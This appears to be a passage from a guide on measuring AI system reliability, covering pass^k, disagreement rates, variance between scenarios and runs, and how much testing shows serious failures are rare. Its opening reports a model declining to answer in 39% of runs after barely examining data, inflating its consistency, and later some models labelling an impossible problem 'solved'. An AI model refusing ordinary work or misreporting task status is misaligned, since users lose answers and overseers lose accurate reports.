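The satellite results come from *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on how the land at 56 sites had changed over up to four decades. Each model answered every question three times. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash had almost the same pass rate on the 226 questions that had a definite answer, but DeepSeek Flash answered 49 of them correctly in some runs and wrongly in others, compared with 18 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was consistent partly because it often declined to answer, and declining the same question three times counts as consistent. On questions about what was on the ground, it replied in 39% of runs that there was too little evidence, often after hardly looking at the data.

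### Scenarios the system solves every time, sometimes or never

A tester can learn more from repeated runs by sorting the cases into those the system solved in every run, in only some runs and in none. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) did this for methods of diagnosing the causes of faults, with three runs per case. Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved in only some runs fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model solved few cases that the weaker one never solved, and its main advantage was that it solved cases in every run that the weaker one solved only sometimes.

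The three groups need different fixes. If the system never solves a scenario, it may lack information or a tool it needs, or the answer key may be wrong. If it solves a scenario only sometimes, it has what it needs, and the engineers should look for the point where successful and failed runs diverge.

Unclear instructions are one cause of inconsistent results. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the apparent inconsistency had come from agents interpreting the same request in different reasonable ways, only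 some of which the grader accepted.

Faulty tools can also reduce consistency with little effect on the best result across runs. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran each task three times and deliberately made some tools fail. The share of tasks that models completed at least once (pass@3) stayed fairly stable, while the share they completed every time fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Measuring only pass@3 would have missed most of this decline.

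### How often two runs disagree

pass^k combines accuracy and consistency in one number. The disagreement rate measures consistency more directly, as the probability that two runs of the same scenario give different results. Two runs disagree if the first succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse, so for one scenario

disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is zero when the system always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is 0.5.

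The error rate limits how large the average can be. If *e* is the average error rate across all scenarios, then

average disagreement = 2e(1 − e) − 2 × (variance of *p* between scenarios).

If each case has only one possible wrong answer, two independent runs of a system with error rate e will disagree on at most 2e(1 − e) of cases on average, because the variance of the error rate across cases can't be negative. For a system that is 99% accurate, this limit is 1.98%. If there are several possible wrong answers, two wrong answers can also differ from each other, but this raises the limit only slightly, to 1 − (1 − e)², or 1.99%.

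At 95% accuracy, two runs will disagree on at most 9.5% of decisions on average. The invented benefits office's system would reach that limit if *p*, the probability of a correct decision, were 0.95 for every application. A second run would then reverse about 3,800 of the year's 40,000 decisions.

To estimate the disagreement rate from more than two runs, the tester calculates the fraction of pairs of runs that disagree. For example, four successes and one failure form ten pairs, four of which disagree, so the rate is 0.40.

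Outcome consistency, one of the twelve reliability metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose, uses the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. If the tester knew the true *p*, the score would equal 1 minus twice the disagreement rate.

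With few runs, the score is too high. Its expected value is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/n.

When *p* is 0.5, the score should be 0, but with five runs its expected value is 0.2. Five runs cannot split evenly, so even the most balanced result scores 0.04, and a chance split of four to one scores 0.36. Twenty runs reduce the expected value to 0.05, so testers should not compare scores based on different numbers of runs. Calculating the score from the share of pairs of runs that disagree avoids this bias. With four successes in five runs, 40% of pairs disagree, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in their calculation after an early version of the paper, so anyone who reuses the metric should take it from the later version.

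A system that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found small models to be as consistent as large ones, although they suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. The metric also hardly distinguishes between highly accurate systems, because any system that is 99% accurate must score at least 0.96. It is most informative for systems with middling pass rates, but few organisations would let such systems make important decisions.

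### Why rewording is a separate test

Running the same form repeatedly does not test whether the system treats differently worded forms consistently. If engineers removed all randomness from the invented office's system, the same form would always produce the same decision, so the disagreement rate would be zero and pass^k would equal the pass rate for any *k*. But given two applicants in the same position, the system could still approve the one who writes "I was laid off in March" every time and refuse the one who writes "my job ended on 14 March" every time.

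Repeating a run with the same input measures randomness in the system and its tools. Rewording a case without changing its correct answer measures whether the system depends on details that should not matter. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested both. When they removed the randomness from three models' choice of words, pass^3 rose by about 5 points for two of them and fell by about 6 for the third. In a separate experiment, they made cosmetic changes to the agent's screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61% to 56%. The changes had no significant effect on GPT-5 or Kimi 2.5.

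Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording as accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. This ratio can stay at 1 even when rewording changes individual decisions. Suppose a system decides 90 of 100 applications correctly. If rewording makes eight right decisions wrong and eight wrong ones right, the ratio is still 1, although 16 applicants would have received a different decision if they had worded their forms differently.

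Comparing results scenario by scenario avoids this. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on one wording and *q* on another, runs of different wordings disagree more often than runs of the same wording, and the difference is exactly

(p − q)².

To separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness, a tester can run two wordings of each scenario twice each, then subtract the disagreement rate between runs of the same wording from the rate between runs of different wordings. For example, if a system makes a particular decision 95% of the time under one wording and 75% under the other, runs of the same wording disagree 23.5% of the time on average, and runs of different wordings disagree 27.5% of the time. The change in wording adds 4 percentage points, and the rest of the inconsistency is ordinary randomness.

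Language models can write the variants. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests the analysis of language and literature, a model was told to reword 222 questions in up to ten ways each while keeping the meaning and the expected answer. The model repeatedly failed to produce variants of two questions, so the researchers reworded those with a fixed rule. Someone also has to check that the correct answer has not changed. If a rewritten application leaves out the word "part-time", the applicant may no longer be eligible, and the grader would mark a correct refusal as a failure. Variants should also differ in the ways that real applications do, including spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and facts in an unusual order. Ten variants of one application still count as only one scenario when estimating the pass rate.

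### Combining repetition and variation

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured both kinds of consistency together. They wrote 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related questions, each family built from one original.

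Ordinary pass^4 is the probability that a model answers one question correctly in all of four runs. Family pass^4 is the probability that it answers every question in a family of four related questions correctly in all four runs. This is stricter than requiring one right answer to each question. A model that is right 96% of the time would miss that easier target in at most 16% of families, since it has four chances to fail at 4% each.

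Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96–98% of questions correctly in a single run. Their family pass@4 was 100%, so every family was within their ability, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family metrics ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception errors than with questions about text and symbols.

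These results show that a model can have a very high pass rate on easy questions and still be inconsistent on related ones. They overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four runs. An organisation that builds families from a random sample of its own cases will get a lower but more relevant figure. The invented office could take 200 past applications, write three variants of each and report the share of families in which every decision was right.

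### Changing a fact that should change the answer

A system could do well on reworded cases while ignoring most of their content. For instance, a system that approves everyone gives the same decision for every wording. Testers therefore also need pairs of cases that look almost the same but have different correct decisions.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, built 30 such pairs from problems in mechanics. One version was valid, and the other was physically impossible because the researchers had changed one value or assumption, for example by raising a load past the point where the beam would collapse. Skill at solving problems did not reliably predict whether a model would notice the change. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, while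 Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

Three newer models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those, the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected version of the problem, but still gave the original the status "solved". Software that read only the status would have missed the warning.

The invented office can write pairs of applications in which the applicant's income is just below the limit in one and just above it in the other. The system passes only if it approves the first and refuses the second. These pairs test whether the system applies the rule, while reworded applications test whether anything else affects its decision.

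### Choosing k

The right *k* is the number of times the system has to get the same case right for the person who depends on it. Suppose the invented office rechecked each claimant's unchanged details every month, and each check independently had a 99% chance of being right. Then pass^12 would be 89% (0.99¹²), and about one in nine claimants would get at least one wrong decision during the year. pass^12 would therefore describe the service better than the 99% pass rate.

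pass^k is the wrong tool for a task with several different steps. The tester should run the whole task as one scenario, because the steps have different success rates and a mistake in one can affect the next.

pass@k suits work in which extra attempts do no harm and something can reliably pick out the successful one. A programmer can generate five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests. The benefits office has no such check. If the system made five decisions on one application, nobody would know which were right without deciding the case by hand, and the first might already have gone out as a refusal letter.

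The choice of *k* strongly affects the result. A system that succeeds 95% of the time on every scenario has a pass^3 of 86%, a pass^8 of 66% and a pass^20 of 36%. A supplier could choose a *k* that makes its product look dependable, while a rival could choose one that makes it look useless. The organisation should therefore choose *k* before testing and report the pass rate alongside pass^*k*.

A few successful runs are also weak evidence about a single scenario. If *p* is 0.9, the system has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examined prompts from a safety benchmark that had produced no failure in five runs, and found that some failed when they were run more times. A method based on the prompts' text helped predict which ones. The 10% it ranked as most likely to fail contained 25% of one model's hidden failures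 and 19% of another's, while a random 10% would be expected to contain 10%. An organisation could use a ranking like this to choose which prompts to run more often when searching for faults, but not to estimate how common faults are.

### Systems that decide each case only once

The hypothetical office decides each application once, so one could object that pass^k lowers its system's score for failures in runs that will never take place. The objection is right about the number of errors. Suppose system D is right 98% of the time on every application, while system E is always right on 92% of applications and always wrong on the other 8%.

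| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 98% | 92% |
| pass^8 | 85% | 92% |
| Disagreement between two runs | 3.9% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions a year | 800 | 3,200 |

An office that chose by pass^8 would choose E and make four times as many wrong decisions.

Consistency still matters to people who apply only once, because they can compare their decision with someone else's. Under system D, two applicants with identical forms would get different decisions about 4% of the time, and the office could not give the refused applicant a reason for the difference. Repeatable errors are also easier to trace. If engineers read the cases that system E gets wrong, they may find that most result from one misread rule, but D's errors may have nothing in common.

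Consistent errors, on the other hand, fall on the same people every time, however often they resubmit the form, and those people may all belong to one group, such as the self-employed. A system with a perfect consistency score can therefore still have the more harmful pattern of errors.

For decisions that a system makes once, the office should judge accuracy by the two error rates and consistency by the disagreement rate. The disagreement rate measures how often two people in the same position would receive different decisions, and it doesn't depend on an arbitrary *k*. If the office has already shown that the system is at least 99% accurate, repeating every scenario adds little to the overall assessment, because overall disagreement can't exceed 2%. It should still repeat scenarios from groups with higher error rates. Among eligible self-employed applicants, who are wrongly refused 5% of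 the time, as many as 9.5% could get a different decision on a second run.

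## Whether to spend the test budget on more scenarios or more runs

Spending the test budget on more scenarios usually improves a pass-rate estimate more than spending it on repeated runs, because rerunning a scenario doesn't show how the system handles other cases. The size of the advantage depends on how much results vary between scenarios and between runs of the same scenario.

### The two parts of the variance

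Suppose a tester draws *M* scenarios at random and runs each one *N* times, and each run of scenario *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ. Let τ² be the variance of pᵢ between scenarios. Even if the tester knew pᵢ exactly for every scenario drawn, the average over the *M* scenarios would have a variance of τ²/M, because a different draw could have contained easier or harder scenarios.

The runs add variance of their own. One run of scenario *i* has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging *N* runs divides this by *N*. If *q* is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all scenarios, the runs contribute q/(NM) to the variance of the overall pass rate. Adding the two parts gives

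variance = (τ² + q/N)/M.

Adding scenarios (increasing *M*) shrinks both parts, while adding runs per scenario (increasing *N*) shrinks only the second. With one run per scenario, the formula reduces to the single-run formula, because τ² + q always equals p(1 − p), where *p* is the true pass rate. Two runs of the same scenario disagree at a rate of 2q.

A hypothetical system has a pass rate of 90%, with a variance of τ² = 0.06 between scenarios and q = 0.03 between runs of the same scenario. If it is tested on M scenarios, the variance of the estimated pass rate is 0.09/M with one run per scenario and 0.066/M with five. Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 0.06/M, a third less than with one run. Doubling the number of scenarios halves the variance. With a budget of 200 runs, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for 100 scenarios run twice and 2.1 points for 200 scenarios run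 once.

The advantage of testing more scenarios over repeating runs is larger when scenarios differ more. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs in which τ² is five times *q*. Running 100 scenarios four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten scenarios 40 times each.

### Why 400 runs are not 400 scenarios

Testers sometimes put the total number of runs into the single-run formula, as if every run were a new scenario. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated this mistake with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, whose true success rates they drew evenly between 0 and 1. The pass rate was 48%. The correct standard error is 0.073, but treating all 400 runs as independent gives 0.025. The correct 95% interval is about 34% to 63%, while the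 wrong one is 43% to 53%. When they increased the number of runs, the wrong standard error kept shrinking, although there were still only 20 tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the formula for independent runs when they explain confidence intervals, although it contradicts the variance formula they use to divide a budget. A tester can avoid treating the runs as independent by averaging the runs of each scenario, calculating the standard deviation of those *M* averages and dividing it by √M. The result accounts for both parts of the variance, so the tester doesn't need to estimate τ² and *q* separately.

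The correct standard error also depends on the claim. It is 0.073 for a claim about future tasks like the 20 in the simulation. For a claim about those 20 tasks alone, the differences between them are not a source of error, so only the q/(NM) term remains and the standard error is 0.020. The tester can make this second standard error as small as needed by adding runs.

Repeated runs are therefore suited to engineers retesting a fixed set of cases that failed before. The hypothetical benefits office, however, is making a claim about next year's applications, so it needs to use the larger standard error.

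### The best number of runs

A new scenario usually costs more than another run of an old one, which is a reason to run each scenario more than once. Let *a* be the cost of adding a scenario and *b* the cost of a run. A test then costs M(a + bN), so a budget *B* pays for B/(a + bN) scenarios. Substituting this for *M* gives

variance = (τ² + q/N)(a + bN)/B = (aτ² + bq + bτ²N + aq/N)/B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on *N*. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

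N = √((a/b) × (q/τ²)).

Suppose the invented office pays caseworkers $40 to establish the right answer to each application and pays $1 for each run. With q/τ² = 0.5, the best number of runs per application is √20, or about 4.5. The next table shows what a budget of $9,000 would buy.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | ±4.0 points |
| 2 | 214 | ±3.7 points |
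| 4 | 204 | ±3.6 points |
| 5 | 200 | ±3.6 points |
| 10 | 180 | ±3.7 points |
| 20 | 150 | ±4.0 points |

Anything from two to ten runs per scenario gives almost the same precision, but different costs can move the best number outside that range. If a person had to grade every run, raising the cost of a run to $10, the best number would fall to between one and two. If the office already had thousands of applications with reliable answers, a new scenario would cost nothing extra, and the office should run each one once. Once a tester has used every available scenario, more runs are the only way left to reduce the variance.

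For a fixed budget, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead uses disagreements between runs of the same task to limit the possible estimation error, so the confidence interval narrows when the runs agree.

### How the variance splits in practice

The intraclass correlation, τ²/(τ² + q), is the share of single-run variance that lies between scenarios. Extra runs could remove at most the rest, which is run-to-run variance. Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation on GAIA, the general-assistant test, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents. They ran each question 64 times. Sediqin and colleagues ran 87 professional tasks five times each.

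*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in spoken conversations with a simulated caller, using 213 customer-service and staff-support scenarios. For metrics that a program could compute, such as whether the agent completed the task, differences between runs accounted for 53% to 100% of the variance.

| Test | System | Variance between scenarios | Best number of runs at $40 and $1 |
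|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 3 |
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-5 with search | 77% | 3 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 74% | 4 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 50% | 6 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o with search | 30% | 10 |
| Voice agents | Several | 0–47% | 7 or more |

Voice agents are the clearest exception to the preference for more scenarios, because each run is a new conversation and a single misheard confirmation code can change the result. Even so, the scenarios differed in difficulty. GPT-Realtime-1.5 failed the overall accuracy standard in all five runs of 29% of scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard, that would have happened in only about 4%.

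Mustahsan and colleagues also propose using the intraclass correlation to measure an agent's consistency, but it does this poorly. They classify GPT-4o's correlation of 30% on the hardest GAIA questions as poor reliability and GPT-5's 77% on the easiest as good. Based on their figures, two runs of GPT-4o would disagree on about 9% of the hardest questions, and two runs of GPT-5 on about 11% of the easiest. GPT-4o's correlation is low mainly because it failed nearly every question, so its results varied little from one question to the next. The disagreement rate is a better measure of consistency, though the intraclass correlation is useful for dividing a test budget between scenarios and runs.

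An organisation can estimate its own split from a small pilot, but it has to run each scenario at least twice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains that with a single run nobody can tell whether a model is unusually weak on an item or was merely unlucky. If p̂ is a scenario's observed pass rate, the estimates are

q = average of p̂(1 − p̂) × N/(N − 1)

τ² = variance of p̂ between scenarios − q/N.

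The subtraction matters because luck also makes scenarios look more different than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues left it out, which accounts for most of the fall in their estimate for GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. A pilot doesn't have to be very precise, since a wide range of *N* gives nearly the same margin of error.

### When more runs are worth the money

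An organisation that wants to estimate pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of a scenario succeed, needs at least *k* runs of each scenario. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact sampling variance of the unbiased estimate for one scenario:

variance = Σᵣ [C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k)] × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ),

where *r* goes from 1 to *k*. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. The expression in square brackets is the probability that two such sets, chosen at random, have exactly *r* runs in common. Sets that share runs tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than separate sets would.

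For a scenario with p = 0.9, the true pass^3 is 0.73. The standard error of the estimate is 0.44 with three runs, 0.34 with five and 0.16 with 20. Averaging over 200 such scenarios with five runs each reduces it to 0.024. When scenarios differ in difficulty, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the per-scenario pass^k estimates divided by √M, where M is the number of scenarios.

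Once each scenario has *k* runs, adding scenarios is still better than adding runs. If the success probabilities of the invented 90% system follow a beta distribution, going from three runs per scenario to unlimited runs would reduce the variance of the pass^3 estimate by only 23%.

Bogavelli and colleagues estimate pass^5 by raising each scenario's observed pass rate over five runs to the fifth power, which gives figures that are too high on average. Using the observed rate in the variance formula is also unreliable, because it gives a standard error of zero when every run passes.

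Finding unstable scenarios takes more runs than estimating an average. A scenario with p = 0.9 will often pass all five runs, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of including both a success and a failure. Five runs can be unreliable for this purpose. In one set of runs by Sediqin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result varied between pass, partial and fail on 25% of 87 tasks. In a separate set covering 50 of the same tasks, its result varied on 46%.

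The instability may also be limited to a minority of tasks. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved ten, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. A tester who wants to diagnose instability can run every scenario a few times, then use the remaining runs on those with mixed results. This will miss some unstable scenarios that happened to give the same result in the first few runs.

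Extra runs are also more useful when comparing two versions of a system on the same scenarios. Pairing removes the variation in scenario difficulty that affects both versions, but not the random variation between runs. In Miller's 198-question example, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

The formula for the best *N* still applies when comparing two versions if τ² becomes the variance of the difference between their success probabilities and *q* becomes the sum of their run-to-run variances. If both versions have τ² = 0.06 and *q* = 0.03, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is 0.012 and the summed run-to-run variance is 0.06. If each scenario costs $40 and running both versions once costs $2, the best number is ten runs of each version per scenario.

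Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeated runs. Miller considers yes/no questions where a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions, τ², is 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance, q, is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. This reduces q to zero but raises τ² to 1/4, so the total variance of a single run is unchanged and repetition can no longer reduce it. If a system answers in one token without reasoning first, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct token directly, which removes the run-to-run variance with a single run.

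### Scenarios that share a template or document

Scenarios can also resemble one another too closely to count as independent. If a model misreads a document, it may get every question about that document wrong. Suppose that scenarios come in groups of *m* and that results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the pass rate is then larger than it would be for independent scenarios by a factor called the design effect:

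design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scenarios that would be equally informative.

Suppose the invented office needs 630 scenarios and creates them by writing ten versions of each of 63 real applications, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is only 170. At a pass rate of 95%, the margin of error is 3.3 points instead of 1.7. The office needs more original applications, because writing more versions of these 63 can never raise the effective sample size above 63/0.3, or 210.

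Miller measured the effect on three published tests by comparing ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about passages | 9,622 | 588 passages | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
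| MGSM, mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 problems | 3.5 | about 700 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is only about a third of RACE-H's. The number of questions alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate a test's precision. Nguyen found that results on coding tasks from the same software repository tended to be correlated, and treated each repository as a group when comparing agents.

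Repeated runs are an extreme case of the same problem, where the scenario is the group and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. For the invented system with τ² = 0.06 and q = 0.03, the correlation is 0.67. Five runs of one scenario therefore give as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.67), or about 1.4, independent scenarios, and unlimited runs give as much as 1.5.

### More than two sources of variation

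Wording, graders and supporting software can also change a result. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological testing, extends the two-part calculation to any number of these sources of variation, called facets. A first study varies the facets and estimates how much variance each contributes. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the precision of a planned test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does this for a chosen number of items, prompt wordings and repetitions.

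If the invented office writes each scenario in *V* wordings and runs each wording *N* times, the variance becomes

(τ² + w/V + q/(VN))/M,

where *w* is the variance between wordings of the same scenario. Suppose that τ² = 0.05, w = 0.01 and q = 0.03. Five runs of one wording give 0.066/M, but one run of each of five wordings gives 0.058/M. An organisation that can reword cases cheaply should therefore spread its runs over several wordings, unless it needs repeated runs of the same wording to measure consistency.

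The tester has to decide which sources of variation the claim covers. The 95% intervals in *Hidden Measurement Error* allow for variation between language-model judges. When the judges were fixed, those intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time. They were wider than necessary because they allowed for judges the tester would never use.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. It measured the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences, where 1 is perfect. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a model plus its harness), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, because changing the harness often changed which model did best. Even unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by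 no more than about 0.10, because the benchmarks tried each model with too few harnesses. For a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

The hypothetical office is buying a complete system, so variation between harnesses matters to it only if the supplier changes the harness. A reliable ranking does not guarantee an accurate pass rate because, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, a judge can raise everyone's marks without changing the ranking.

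## How much testing it takes to show that serious failures are rare

An organisation can tolerate very few serious failures, so showing that they are rare takes far more scenarios than measuring ordinary errors. Suppose the invented benefits office wants to show that its system discloses another person's record in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications. The 630 scenarios that can show 95% accuracy are too few, because a system that disclosed a record in 1 in 500 applications, twice the limit, would have a 28% chance of completing all 630 without a disclosure.

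### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose that each scenario has the same probability *p* of ending in a serious failure, independently of the others. The probability of *n* scenarios without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants a system at the limit to have only a 5% chance of passing by luck, so it sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after *n* scenarios without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

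If the test may contain up to *r* failures, the office needs the *n* for which

Σᵢ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where *i* goes from 0 to *r*. Each failure allowed makes the test longer.

| Limit to be shown | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |

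(All figures are for 95% confidence. Those for one and two failures are rounded.)

The office has to choose the permitted number of failures before it starts testing. If it planned to allow none, saw one in the first 2,995 scenarios and then extended the test to 4,740, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Allowing no failures gives the shortest test, but good systems often fail it. A system with a third of the permitted failure rate would pass only 37% of the time. A system would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 13,400 to have an 80% chance of passing. If the office allowed two failures in 6,290 scenarios, a rate of about 1 in 4,100 would give the same chance.

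These figures also assume that the grader detects every serious failure. If it detected only 90% of disclosures, the office would need 3,328 clean scenarios instead of 2,995.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, because it allows 40 disclosures a year if the office handles 40,000 applications. To show that the average is no more than one a year, the office would need to run about 120,000 scenarios without a disclosure, equal to three years of applications. At the invented price of $1 a run, this would cost about $120,000. The cost would rise to about $4.9 million if caseworkers also had to determine the right decision for each application, at $40 each, but a program can look for most disclosures without knowing who is eligible.

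### Why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability

For some systems the required number of tests is out of reach. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a scenario gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

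A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. It would also have to cause no deaths, although cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three on average. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so by the simplest calculation, a test based on injuries would need only 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

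Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion about aircraft. Suppose flight software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

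Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a clean test implies about the future. If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no other evidence about it, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The software therefore has only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. If the invented office had handled 2,995 applications without a disclosure, the probability of handling the next 40,000 without one would be 2,995/42,995, or 7%.

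These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that each trial has the same, independent chance of failure. Both assumptions usually make the system look better than it is. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. AI agents are especially likely to violate independence, because an agent with memory can carry a mistake from one task to the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* excludes such agents from its model for this reason.

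The argument applies to extreme requirements, however, and many AI systems do not have them. Butler and Finelli themselves describe an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. The expected test time is about

R × K × t / P,

where *R* is the time one test takes, *K* is the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, *t* is the length of the mission and *P* is the permitted probability of failure during it. With *R* at a tenth of a second and their one-in-a-billion requirement, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input a month needs 16 days.

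The invented office is closer to the slow system. One disclosure a year is about 0.0001 per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. If each application took a minute and the office ran 100 copies of the system at once, it could test 120,000 applications in 20 hours, though finding that many realistic applications would be harder than running them.

### Why repeated runs do not count as new scenarios

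The office might try to reach 3,000 runs by testing 300 applications ten times each. This works only if every application is equally likely to cause a disclosure, but failures tend to be concentrated in particular inputs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, showed that a model's failures can cluster on particular inputs. They used simple mathematics problems whose names and numbers they could vary, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They ran each version many times and took the majority answer, which removes most random slips. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Testing only other fractions, even thousands of times, would have missed most of these failures.

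Suppose that the invented system discloses a record whenever the applicant shares a name and date of birth with someone else, and that 1 in 500 applicants do. There is a 55% chance that a test of 300 applications includes no such applicant, so that none of the 3,000 runs discloses a record even though the true disclosure rate is twice the limit. A test of 3,000 different applications would miss the problem only about 0.25% of the time. Without evidence that failures are spread evenly, 300 applications support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100, however often the office runs them.

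### Using evidence from before the test

A Bayesian calculation starts from an assumption, called the prior, which can include earlier evidence and so reduce the number of tests needed. For example, if the hypothetical office treated its experience with a similar system as equivalent to 2,000 scenarios without a serious failure, it would need to run about 1,000 new scenarios instead of 3,000.

The weak point is that the office has to justify the 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing. The assessor has to be almost certain of that figure before the test begins.

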